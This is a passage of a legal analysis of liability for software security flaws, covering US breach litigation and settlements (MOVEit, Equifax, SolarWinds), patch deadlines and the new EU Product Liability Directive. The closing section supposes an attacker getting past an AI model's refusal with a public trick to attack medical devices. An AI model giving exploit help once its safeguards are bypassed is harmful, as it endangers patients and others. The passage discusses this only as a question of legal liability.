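The figures for the Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that handles student records, come from MLex's *US judge approves $9.95 million data breach settlement with National Student Clearinghouse* (2025), and those for Nuance from ThinkAdvisor's *Firm Hit by MOVEit Data Breach May Settle for $8.5M* (2025). Bank of America and Ernst & Young are jointly responsible for their payment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of America, Ernst & Young Pay $2.5 Million in MOVEit Case* (2026). Law360's *BofA, EY Strike $2.5M Deal To Settle MOVEit Breach Claims* (2026) reported that more than 100 other defendants still faced claims at that point.

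Union Bank agreed to pay while denying any fault, so its settlement reveals little about who was to blame. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff’s Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026), written by the victims' lawyers, sets out both sides. Progress told the Nebraska bank about the flaw on about May 31, the last day of the thefts. The bank took its copy of the program offline and installed the patches promptly as they came out. It argued that it could not have been negligent in using a trusted program that thousands of businesses and governments also used. The victims replied that the bank should have added its own protections and that Progress should have warned users that the program was "not set it and forget it".

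Its customers will not get much. They can claim up to $2,500 for ordinary losses and $10,000 for extraordinary ones, or take $100 without proving a loss. Even before legal fees, $2.4 million would cover the $100 payment for only 24,000 people, about 12% of those affected, but the arrangement works because most people never file a claim.

By mid-2026, only one customer had sued Progress in the combined case to recover these costs, and one insurer was trying to recover what it had paid a customer. Liability caps in the licences are probably part of the reason there were so few claims, and some customers may be waiting to see how the victims' claims turn out.

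Responding to the MOVEit attack cost Progress $2.6 million after insurance in the six months to May 2026, about half a percent of its revenue. Over the same period, it spent $55 million buying back shares. Its recurring revenue was up 2% from a year earlier, and existing customers were spending almost as much as before. These figures cover all of its products, and a large judgment would make the attack much more expensive for Progress. So far, though, neither the courts nor customers have given other vendors much financial reason to look for SQL injection flaws.

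### When investors sue instead

Shareholders can avoid nearly all of these barriers because they sue over what a company said about its security and do not need to prove that the software was defective. The best-known example is SolarWinds. Russian intelligence planted malicious code in updates to the company's network-management program, and about 18,000 customers had installed them by the time the attack came to light in December 2020. Because this was a break-in at the vendor and not a coding error, it is weak evidence about liability for known classes of flaw, but the lawsuits still help show who gets paid.

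SolarWinds had published a statement saying that it followed good security practices, including using strong passwords. Investors sued, claiming the statement was false. In March 2022 a federal judge in Texas let most of their case proceed, and the company then settled for $26 million, more than three times what Accellion offered the people whose data was stolen. The money went to investors whose shares had fallen, not to the customers who had to clean up their networks.

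Other attempts failed. Delaware's courts dismissed a suit accusing SolarWinds's directors of neglecting cybersecurity. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief in 2023. A judge in New York dismissed most of that case in July 2024, leaving mainly the fraud claim about the security statement. The commission dropped the rest in November 2025, so no court ruled on whether the statement was fraudulent.

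A vendor can reduce this risk by promising less, but that doesn't make its code more secure. Its own scans can also increase the risk. A public company that has a list of 5,000 confirmed flaws will have trouble defending a web page that describes its software as secure.

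## What operators pay after a breach

People whose data is stolen usually sue the operator, which held their records and often dealt with them directly. Every US state also requires the operator to notify them of the theft, while a vendor normally has to warn only its own customers. The letter victims receive therefore names the operator, and many never learn whose software the thieves exploited.

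Vendors face more of these suits than they used to. IAPP's *Understanding emerging digital litigation trends in the US* describes "hub-and-spoke" cases, in which victims sue a vendor along with the many organizations that used it. The MOVEit litigation follows that pattern, and most of its settlements so far have also come from organizations other than the vendor.

### Has anyone been hurt yet?

To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means they have suffered a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This test is hard to apply to data breaches because a thief may use a stolen Social Security number next week, in ten years or never.

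The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and one man could not buy a car as a result. According to *Data Breach Class Action Review* (2025), the Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had standing. TransUnion had not sent the files of the other 6,000-plus people to anyone. The law firm BCLP's *TransUnion v. Ramirez* draws from the case the general rule that a risk of harm that never materializes does not support a claim for damages.

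In a breach case, the operator can cite this ruling to argue that its customers are like the 6,000, since nobody has misused their data yet. The customers can cite it too, arguing that they are like the 1,853 because an outsider has their records.

Lower courts have disagreed about standing. In *VIDEO – DMCAR Trend #6*, Maatman and Riley contrast two rulings from 2025. A court in Georgia found standing where criminals had already misused the claimant's information. A court in North Carolina dismissed a suit by nine former employees of the restaurant chain Bojangles. Eight of them could point only to a risk of future harm. The ninth had fraudulent charges on a debit card but did not claim to have given Bojangles the card number.

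The Supreme Court had a chance in 2026 to settle when data breach victims have standing to sue in federal court. A federal appeals court had allowed two people to sue because their driver's license numbers had appeared on the dark web, and the insurer that lost the numbers appealed. The parties then settled, and the Court dismissed the appeal (Mealey's, *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision*, 2026). Victims who fail in federal court can try a state court, where the rules may be more lenient, though the Illinois Supreme Court has thrown out a breach suit for lack of standing.

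An operator's liability can therefore depend on what the thieves do with the data, which has nothing to do with how well the operator protected it.

### What the victims claim

Most complaints include several claims in case the judge rejects some of them. Negligence is the most common claim. It applies to operators much as it does to vendors, and plaintiffs have the same difficulty recovering purely financial losses.

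A second claim relies on an implied contract, a promise that a court infers from how people behaved. When a patient has to give a clinic a Social Security number to see a doctor, a court may find that the clinic promised in return to protect it. This claim can avoid the economic loss rule, which doesn't stop people from enforcing their contracts. It is weaker against a company that got the data from someone else, as credit agencies usually do.

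The third type of claim uses consumer protection statutes, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. A privacy policy that promises reasonable security can be evidence of deception if the operator left its passwords in a plain text file. California also lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving any loss, when a breach results from a failure to maintain reasonable security. An operator that lost the records of a million Californians this way could in theory owe at least $100 million.

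### The patch that Equifax did not install

Equifax, another large US credit agency, had a website where people could dispute errors in their credit reports. It ran on Apache Struts, a free open-source program. On March 8, 2017, the US government publicly warned of a flaw in Struts that let attackers run commands on a server. A patch was already available.

Equifax's security team ordered staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had, according to the FTC (2019), the main US consumer protection agency. The employee who knew the company used Struts was not on the relevant email list. Equifax also scanned its systems for the vulnerable software and found none.

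GAO's *Data Protection*, a report by the congressional watchdog, says that on March 10, two days after the warning, intruders scanned Equifax's systems, found the flaw and confirmed that they could run commands, but took nothing. On May 13, 66 days after the warning, attackers began stealing data through the website. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords that let them move from the website's three databases to 48 others, and they ran about 9,000 queries. An expired security certificate kept Equifax from detecting the theft for 76 days.

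The thieves took the personal details of about 147 million people, including 145.5 million Social Security numbers. More than 300 class actions followed. The judge dismissed the claims under the federal credit reporting statute and Georgia's consumer statute, but let the negligence claims proceed.

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million: $300 million for consumers, $175 million for the states and $100 million for a federal regulator. It also agreed to add up to $125 million for consumers if the $300 million ran out. A few people objected that victims who had not suffered identity theft had no standing to sue. Judge Martin (2021), in *In re Equifax Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, rejected that argument because the thieves had taken so much sensitive data that the victims' risk of identity theft was substantial. The ruling came three weeks before *TransUnion*.

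The Equifax settlement let victims claim up to $20,000 for documented losses, $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent dealing with the breach, and years of free credit monitoring. Those who already had credit monitoring could ask for up to $125 in cash instead. But the settlement capped these cash payments at $31 million in total, enough for only 248,000 full payments, and more than a tenth of the 147 million victims filed claims of some kind. Krebs on Security (2022) estimated that most people who took the cash got less than $10.

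The first cash payments from the Equifax breach settlement went out in December 2022, and the last went out two years later. Equifax's *Settlement Claims Administrator Sending Final Payments* puts the total for cash alternatives, lost time and out-of-pocket losses at about $70 million, or 48 cents for each person affected. The victims' lawyers received $77.5 million.

### Large settlements, small payments

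Later settlements look much the same. The averages below divide each fund by the number of people affected, before legal fees and other costs.

| Settlement | Fund | People affected | Average per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equifax, 2019 | $380.5 million, including legal fees | 147 million | $2.59 |
| Comcast, final approval May 2026 | $117.5 million | About 36 million | $3.27 |
| AT&T, breach of 2019, final approval October 2026 | $149 million | 73 million | $2.04 |
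| AT&T, breach of 2024, final approval October 2026 | $28 million | Nearly 109 million | $0.26 |
| Flagstar Bank, preliminary approval March 2026 | $31.5 million | More than 2 million | Under $16 |

The Comcast and Flagstar amounts come from Maatman and Riley (2026), in *Duane Morris Class Action Review*, and the AT&T figures from ConsumerAffairs' *$177 million AT&T class action settlement may affect you*.

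People who file a claim get more than the average because few others file. AT&T customers filed roughly 4.38 million claims, about one for every 40 people in the two groups. In *AT&T Customers Could Get $5K in $177M Settlement*, AARP expects most claimants to receive about $40 for the first breach or $6.50 to $8.10 for the second. Comcast's customers could choose a cash payment that the court initially estimated at $50.

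These are the largest cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Data Breach Lawsuits Total $155M Amid Cybersecurity Failures* reports that 73 settlements between August 2024 and February 2025 averaged about $3 million.

### Hardly any suits reach trial

Duane Morris, the law firm where Maatman and Riley work, counted about 1,822 new data privacy and breach class actions in 2025, three times as many as in 2022. Federal judges ruled on 222 motions to dismiss such suits that year. They dismissed 81 cases entirely (36%) and 69 in part (31%), and let 72 go ahead intact (32%). In 2024, they dismissed 39% entirely.

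A suit that isn't dismissed needs a judge's permission to proceed on behalf of all the victims. The two sides usually settle before a judge rules on that request. Judges ruled on only three such requests in 2025 and granted one. In a case against the owner of the restaurant chain Chili's, the judge refused because the court would have had to determine whether thieves had misused each customer's card and how much that had cost the customer.

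Class actions very rarely go to trial. Of 29,858 federal class actions of all kinds that ended between 2023 and 2025, 109 reached trial, or fewer than four in a thousand (Masarek and Hopkins, 2026, *Class Action Litigation Report 2026*). The share may be lower for breach cases. John Yanchunis, who has led many of the biggest breach suits, said in TechTarget's *How and why data breach lawsuits are settled* that he knew of no breach class action that had gone to trial.

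As a result, courts have said little about how careful an operator must be. Tschider (2025), who studied 225 breach cases from 2005 to 2022, calls this body of law stunted.

### Are the sums large enough to change behavior?

Suppose an operator holds records on a million people and has a 1% chance of a breach each year. A settlement of $4 a person would cost $4 million, or an expected $40,000 a year. If repairs and lost business would cost the operator another $5 million, the expected total is $90,000 a year. The operator then has no financial reason to spend $100,000 a year on security that would remove the danger. But if a breach does $100 of harm to each person, forgoing that security is a bad decision, because the security would prevent $1 million a year in expected harm to those people alone.

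Now suppose AI raises the chance of a breach to 5%. The operator's expected cost is $450,000, so the $100,000 looks worth spending. More attacks make operators more careful even if settlements stay small. But this operator would still refuse to spend $1 million to prevent $5 million of harm to its customers.

Settlements show little sign of growing to fill the gap. According to Maatman and Riley, the combined value of the ten largest breach settlements fell from $719 million in 2022 to $516 million in 2025, even though filings tripled over that period.

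Settlements also seem to depend only loosely on fault. The thieves who stole Comcast customers' data in October 2023 got in through a Citrix product six days after Citrix released a patch. The theft at Equifax began 66 days after the public warning, yet Comcast's settlement fund is slightly larger per person. The cases differ in other ways, and Equifax lost more sensitive data, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the legal standard is negligence, but in practice a large operator pays a few dollars per person whether or not it was careful, which is closer to strict liability at a very low price.

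Equifax's settlement changed its behavior in one respect by requiring it to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years, more than all the money it agreed to pay out. The company says it has spent over $1.5 billion on security and technology. But such an order applies only to companies that have already had a major breach.

### How long may an operator wait to patch?

EU law directly regulates the security of many operators. US law has no general deadline for installing patches, but a 2021 CISA directive normally gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newly recorded flaws that attackers were known to be using. The payment card industry's standard allows a month for critical patches, and Britain's NCSC now wants organizations to patch within hours.

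Under the Hand formula, waiting another day to install a patch is reasonable if the delay saves more in testing, overtime and outages than it adds in expected losses to the operator and its customers. The delay starts when the operator knew, or should have known, that the patch existed.

The clinic in the earlier example has a 5% chance over the year of a $2 million breach if it ignores a patch. Suppose installing the patch tonight would cost $10,000 more than waiting two weeks for the next scheduled maintenance. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, waiting adds about $3,800 of expected loss, so the clinic can wait. If attackers build exploits within a day and half of the year's risk falls in those two weeks, waiting adds $50,000, so the clinic should install the patch tonight.

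The size of the possible loss matters as much as its probability. If a breach would do $500 million of harm, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a breach each day amounts to an expected loss of $50,000 a day.

Most operators should not be liable when attackers exploit a flaw one day after its patch, since testing alone can take a day. The exception is an operator that knows attacks are under way and has an easy stopgap, such as taking the server offline for the night. Equifax's order to patch within 48 hours, even if followed, might not have stopped the first intruders, who arrived two days after the warning. Comcast's six days were within the two weeks that federal agencies had to patch at the time. Six days would be much harder to defend in 2026, at least for an internet-facing system at a company with tens of millions of customers.

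An operator that holds sensitive data on an internet-facing server has almost no excuse when attackers exploit a flaw more than 60 days after the patch was released. By then it has had time to test the patch several times, and the FTC's staff treat patching as a basic duty for businesses of any size. A hospital may have to wait for a device maker to approve an update, but it can disconnect the device from the internet in the meantime. Equifax is an example of an operator in this position, and installing the patch even a month late would probably have kept the thieves out.

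Sometimes the operator's own AI scan had revealed the flaw before the breach. If the operator wrote the code, it can repair the flaw and should face the same test as a vendor. If the flaw is in a vendor's product, there may be no patch to install, but the operator can still report the flaw at once, restrict who can reach the program, filter suspicious requests and watch for intruders. Suppose a clinic's scan finds an SQL injection flaw, the vendor takes 30 days to produce a patch, and thieves break in on day 20. The clinic is to blame if it told nobody and left the vulnerable page open to the whole internet, but not for the missing patch.

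A scan can also miss the flaw, as Equifax's did. Security Boulevard's *Whack-a-Mole on Steroids* predicts that lawyers will argue both that relying on an AI scan was negligent and that failing to use one was. These arguments can both be right, because an operator can be careless by not scanning, or by trusting a single clean scan when its own records show that it runs the vulnerable program. Security Boulevard also warns against letting AI install repairs unsupervised, though operators with backups and a quick way to undo an update can safely move faster.

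### State safe harbors

Several states protect operators that follow a recognized security framework, a published set of practices such as NIST's. Ohio passed the first of these laws in 2018. It gives a company a defense to negligence suits over a breach if the company maintains and complies with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The program must suit the company's size, budget and the sensitivity of its data. Utah passed a similar law in 2021.

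Other states offer less protection. In Connecticut, a compliant company can avoid punitive damages but may still have to compensate victims. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024.

Unlike the settlements, these laws give small operators a reason to be careful even if a breach may happen anyway. A clinic without a security expert can also use them to learn roughly what to do. In Ohio, a written policy is not enough, so Equifax could not have relied on an order that its staff never carried out.

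Many security frameworks tell operators to manage vulnerabilities promptly without giving a number of days, and Ohio gives companies up to a year to adapt when a framework changes. An operator that patches monthly could therefore keep its legal protection even though attackers need only a day to exploit a flaw.

Utah's law deals with this better. An operator loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to act on a known remedy within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. That would exclude an operator that ignored the results of its own scan, but it could also favor one that never scanned. Legislators could fix this by treating a public warning about a widely used program as notice to everyone who runs it.

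### Paying for the vendor's bug

Operators object that they are paying for other people's mistakes. Comcast did not write the Citrix code, and the bug in it was a memory error, one of the oldest known classes of flaw. Flagstar has a stronger complaint. One of its two breaches came through Accellion's file-transfer program, and the bank's $31.5 million settlement is nearly four times what Accellion offered to victims across all its customers. The second breach accounts for part of that sum, but the bank is still paying far more than its share of the blame would suggest.

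The usual reply is that only the operator can install patches on its own servers. The operator also decides how much data to keep and how far an intruder can get. The flaw in Struts let attackers into one Equifax website. They reached 48 more databases because Equifax had left passwords unencrypted and had not separated its systems from each other, which no programmer at Apache could have changed. Suing Apache would not have helped the victims much either, since it is a nonprofit that gives its software away. Equifax had chosen free software for a system full of Social Security numbers, and it was responsible for keeping that software up to date.

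This reply is very strong after 60 days but weak after one day. An operator that limited the data it held, monitored its network and still lost records on the first night had no realistic chance to correct the vendor's mistake. It will probably settle with its customers anyway, and the liability cap in its software licence will usually stop it from recovering much of that money from the vendor.

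## When flawed software is a defective product in EU law

American courts are still deciding case by case whether software is a product, but in the EU it is one under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. The directive makes a manufacturer pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective program, even if the manufacturer was careful. When an injured person sues, the vendor cannot rely on a liability cap in its licence or pay less because a hacker contributed to the harm. But the directive covers only harm to people, their property and their private files, and most data breaches cause none of these.

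A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so an injured German will sue under German law. Under Article 3, governments may not give victims more or less protection than the directive does, with a few exceptions.

The new rules apply to products that go on the market after December 8, 2026. The original date was a day later, which would have left products launched on December 9 under neither the old law nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

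Older products stay under a directive from 1985, though the law firm Gibson Dunn warns in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that a later modification or update may bring them under the new rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the test in the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules. A software change creates a new product only if it alters what the product does in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. An ordinary security patch, such as one that closes an SQL injection hole, does neither, so it shouldn't bring an older product under the new rules.

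A downloaded program is harder to date. A vendor that released a version in 2025 will argue that a copy downloaded in 2027 is an old product, and the directive has no specific rule for downloads.

### Which software counts

Article 4(1) of the directive includes software in the definition of a product. This applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet, according to recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help judges interpret the articles. AI systems are products too, and the companies that provide them are manufacturers. Information is not a product, so nobody can sue under the directive over the contents of an e-book or over mere source code.

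A company that sells someone else's program under its own name is also a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. They are strictly liable if a defective agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. An organization that develops software for its own use can also be a manufacturer, so a private hospital that writes its own drug-dosing program may be both vendor and operator.

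Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects a volunteer who publishes code in a public repository. It doesn't protect a developer who charges for the software, or who supplies it in exchange for personal data, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. If a manufacturer builds volunteers' code into a product, the manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by flaws in that code. For example, a patient injured through a flaw in Log4j could sue the company that put Log4j in a medical device, but not the volunteers who wrote it.

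### What makes a program defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expected level of safety depends on what the public at large may expect, not on what a particular buyer hoped for. A claimant does not have to show that the vendor was careless.

Recital 32 confirms that a vulnerability can make a product defective, but not that every vulnerability does. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, says that no software can be guaranteed free of vulnerabilities, and the public probably can't expect a word processor to be. But people can reasonably expect a vendor to use a remedy that has been standard for twenty years. An SQL injection flaw that lets a stranger change a patient's medication would be about as clear a defect as software can have.

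Judges must also consider foreseeable use, the effects of connected products, and cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe. Releasing a patch does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. This is sensible, because vendors would otherwise have a reason to withhold patches.

A court normally judges a product such as a toaster by what people were entitled to expect on the day it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the relevant date under Article 7(2)(e) is the day that control ends. Under Article 4(5), a software vendor keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so a court can judge a program by what people were entitled to expect years after its launch.

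A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defense if faulty software, or the lack of an update needed for safety, caused the defect while the manufacturer still had control. The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have patched a dangerous flaw and didn't can't use this defense.

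Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a software version has the same code, so one successful claim could spare other victims from having to prove the defect, which is the hardest part of their case.

### Finding someone to sue and proving the case

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, along with the manufacturer of any component that made it defective. If the product's manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. If neither of these is based in the EU, the victim can sue the company that stores and ships the goods.

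If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads an average consumer to think it supplies the product itself. These rules may help victims less with downloads, because a program from an American company's website might have no importer and needs no warehouse.

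Under Article 12, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. As an exception, a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software component can agree in advance not to seek reimbursement from that firm, but the victim can still sue the firm.

The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult for someone who has never seen the code. Article 9 therefore lets a victim with a plausible case ask the court to make the vendor disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form.

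The hospital scheduling software vendor with a list of 5,000 confirmed flaws would probably have to hand over the relevant entries. It might also have to hand over its lawyers' emails. The law firm Reed Smith warns in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure.

Article 10 also lets a court presume part of the case, although the vendor can always try to prove the opposite.

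| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

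Known classes of flaw suit these rules well. Engineers have decades of records on what attackers do with a buffer overflow, so a victim should be able to show that the harm is typical of such a flaw. Breaches of mandatory rules should also become easier to find after December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect.

### Does cheap scanning weaken the state-of-the-art defense?

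Under Article 11(1)(e), a vendor is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a vendor can't escape liability by showing that neither it nor its competitors had heard of the flaw.

For most known classes of flaw, this defense was weak long before AI. In 2010, a competent programmer could have spotted a missing prepared statement by reading the right line, even if nobody ever did. The cost of looking is also not part of the test. Under the Hand formula, the hospital software vendor could leave its last 3,000 flaws unrepaired, but it could not call them undiscoverable under the directive, because it had a list of them.

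Cheap scanning matters more for obscure flaws, such as the one that sat in OpenBSD for 27 years. A company selling similar software could argue that a flaw experts missed for decades was beyond the state of knowledge. The claimant would reply that experts already knew how to recognize such errors and had not looked in the right place. Now that an AI model can find the flaw cheaply, the claimant has a much stronger argument, at least for products sold since capable models became widely available. A vendor might still win if only an unreleased model could have found the flaw, because knowledge held only by an AI company is arguably not accessible.

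The other uncertainty is when the flaw must have been undiscoverable. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A vendor could read the "or" as a choice and prove only that the flaw was undiscoverable at launch. But recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a vendor able to send updates must show that the flaw remained undiscoverable throughout that period.

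Suppose a program goes on sale in 2027 with a flaw that no existing method can find. A new AI model can find it in 2029, and attackers exploit the flaw to injure someone in 2030. If only the launch date counts, the vendor has a defense. If the period of control counts and the vendor could still send updates in 2030, the vendor should have kept scanning for flaws and has no defense.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that, because of AI, we can no longer assume a product's exploitable flaws are knowable on the day it ships. This is a better argument for continued scanning than for having courts look only at launch day, though vendors could use it to argue for the latter. A vendor that profits from a program for ten years can rerun a cheap scan whenever the tools improve.

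The defense could be harsh on a vendor if attackers exploit a flaw the day after it becomes discoverable. No vendor can be expected to find, repair and test everything overnight, but the defense depends only on whether the flaw was discoverable. The vendor would have to argue instead that the program was not defective, because the public had no right to expect protection from a flaw that nobody could have found until the day before. Courts will probably have some sympathy with this argument, though less if the vendor waited a month to scan for flaws.

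### Hackers, unpatched software and licence terms

Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a defective product and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a hacker who exploits a vulnerability. Vendors' usual argument, that a criminal caused the harm, therefore does not reduce their liability to the victim if a defect also contributed.

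Article 13(2) of the directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the victim negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm. This is close to the rule Shavell favored for accidents that both sides can help prevent. A partial reduction is better suited to a person who installed an update late than to one who ignored it for a year.

Article 15 bars vendors from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract, and it bars countries from capping that liability. The new directive also drops the 1985 directive's €500 threshold for property damage and its option for countries to cap personal injury claims. The ban would not have helped Mortenson, the construction company whose software caused a bad bid, because only natural persons can claim under the new directive. Vendors and business customers can still agree to cap their liability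 to each other, subject to national contract law.

### What a victim can recover

Article 6 contains a short list of recoverable losses.

| Loss | Covered? |
| --- | --- |
| Death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's home or belongings | Yes, but not to the defective product itself |
| Destruction or corruption of private files | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
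| Destruction of files that also serve a professional purpose | No |
| Damage to property that serves only professional purposes | No |
| Financial loss alone, such as lost sales | No |
| Privacy loss alone, such as leaked medical records | No |

A laptop used for both work and personal purposes is covered, but a file used for both is not. Lawmakers excluded such files to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. For harm on the list, the victim can also recover resulting financial losses, such as wages lost during an illness. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

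The exclusion of privacy loss is the largest gap for known classes of flaw, because thieves usually copy data and leave the original intact. The patients whose records Clop took through MOVEit would have no claim under the directive for the leak itself, however obvious the SQL injection flaw was, and would have to use data protection law instead. The 10,000 clinics are in the same position. If leaked records and lost business were all of the $200 million in yearly harm, the directive would give the vendor no extra reason to pay for a $3 million audit.

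A few victims may be able to get around this by claiming for psychological injury. If thieves publish a patient's therapy notes and the patient develops a medically recognized depression, the claim is for an injury and not for the leak alone. The vendor would reply that product safety does not include keeping data confidential. The text allows either view, but most people whose data leaks do not become ill.

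Old flaws can also outlast the right to sue. A victim has three years to sue from the day they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, unless the victim has already sued. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years. The FreeBSD buffer overflow was 17 years old when Mythos Preview found it, so a similar flaw in a commercial product could be found long after the vendor's liability for the original copies had ended.

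### Countries that are ready and countries that are late

EU governments have until December 9, 2026 to change their laws. In about August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another twelve countries had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law in October, and it applies from December 9, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria is late. As of December 4, its government had still not sent a bill to parliament, although a public consultation had ended on November 12, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

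If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a victim there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, because a directive binds governments. Judges should still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim who loses anyway might be able to claim compensation from the state. Both routes are slower and less certain than suing under a national law that implements the directive.

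Differences between the national laws could also change the outcome of a case. Finland does not allow the state-of-the-art defense at all, so the argument about AI scanning will not arise there. Hungary restricts the defense for medicines, and Germany for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier conditions for the presumption that helps victims with complex technical cases. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this, since it does not expressly allow countries to vary that threshold.

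Denmark wants to keep its rules requiring distributors to prove that they did not make the product dangerous. Belgium's government accepts that the disclosure rules go further than its courts' existing powers. Judges who have rarely ordered companies to open their files may use the new powers cautiously at first.

### A pump, a photo collection and a factory

Suppose the software in a hospital's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' bloodstreams, has a buffer overflow. An attacker exploits it to change a dose, leaving a patient with €600,000 in care costs and lost income. The manufacturer first sold the pump in 2027, and its contract with the hospital caps its liability at €50,000.

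The patient should win against the manufacturer. The pump is a product, the injury is on the list, and the public expects an especially high level of safety from devices that keep people alive. Neither the attacker's crime nor the cap reduces what the manufacturer owes the patient.

The case is harder if the manufacturer released a patch and the hospital ignored it for two months. Recital 51 relieves a manufacturer of liability for missing updates if the product's owner did not install an update the manufacturer supplied. But the patient can argue that the pump was already defective when it went on the market, and that the hospital is a third party whose failure does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. This is the better reading, because only the injured person's own fault counts under Article 13(2), and the patient could not have installed the patch. The manufacturer could try to recover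 some of the money from the hospital under national law.

Suppose attackers use a known class of flaw in a home storage device to erase a family's photographs. Because the files are private, the family can be compensated for the €1,500 it pays a specialist to restore them. If the family has a free backup, it has suffered no material loss. If the photographs are gone for good, the loss is mostly sentimental, and compensation depends on national law. A wedding photographer would get no compensation for client pictures kept on the same device.

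The manufacturer's best defense would be that the family ignored an update. This defense works if the device displayed clear warnings for months, but not if the update was in a menu that few owners open. A single claim is hardly worth a lawyer's time, but consumer organizations can bring many claims together, and even small losses count now that the €500 threshold is gone.

In the last example, ransomware stops a factory for a week and costs its owner €20 million. The owner can recover none of this under the directive, because a company is not a natural person, its machines and files serve professional purposes, and lost production is a financial loss. Its claim depends on its contract with the vendor and on national law, much as in the United States. If the attack also made a machine injure a worker, the worker could sue the vendor as the manufacturer of the defective software, and the vendor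 might have to pay €200,000 for that injury.

### Suing the company whose AI model the criminal used

In each of these attacks, the criminal may have used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit. The factory's claim against the AI developer would fail because the directive does not cover its losses, whoever the defendant is. The patient and the family could bring a claim, though it might not succeed, because the directive treats an AI system as a product and its provider as a manufacturer.

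The new rules apply only if the model went on the market after December 8, 2026, or if a later change was large enough to make it a new product. The developer of an open-weight model might also claim the exemption for noncommercial open-source software. That argument is weak if the developer is a company that gives the model away to attract paying customers, because the directive covers commercial supply even when it is free.

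The victim's main difficulty is showing that the model was defective. The pump was defective because it let a stranger change the dose. A model that writes a working exploit has done what its user asked, and the same ability helps vendors find flaws in their own code. Article 13(1) prevents a manufacturer from avoiding liability by blaming a criminal once the victim has shown that its product was defective, but it does not make a product defective because a criminal used it.

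The victim would argue that hacking is a foreseeable use of the model. The recitals extend foreseeable use to some misuse, but their examples are children and machine operators who lose concentration. Recital 46 limits foreseeable use to lawful behavior in its explanation of when an obvious malfunction proves a defect. A court could still decide that the general test of defect covers some crimes, particularly if everyone knew that criminals were using the model this way, but little in the text supports that reading.

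A better claim would focus on the model's safeguards. Suppose a developer advertised that its model would refuse to attack medical devices, and an attacker got past the refusal with a trick that had been public for six months. A product's presentation helps determine how much safety people may expect, so the victim could argue that the model fell short of the developer's own promise. If the developer had also broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such attacks, the court would presume a defect. The state-of-the-art defense would help little, because the trick was already public. However, developers could protect themselves from such claims by promising less.

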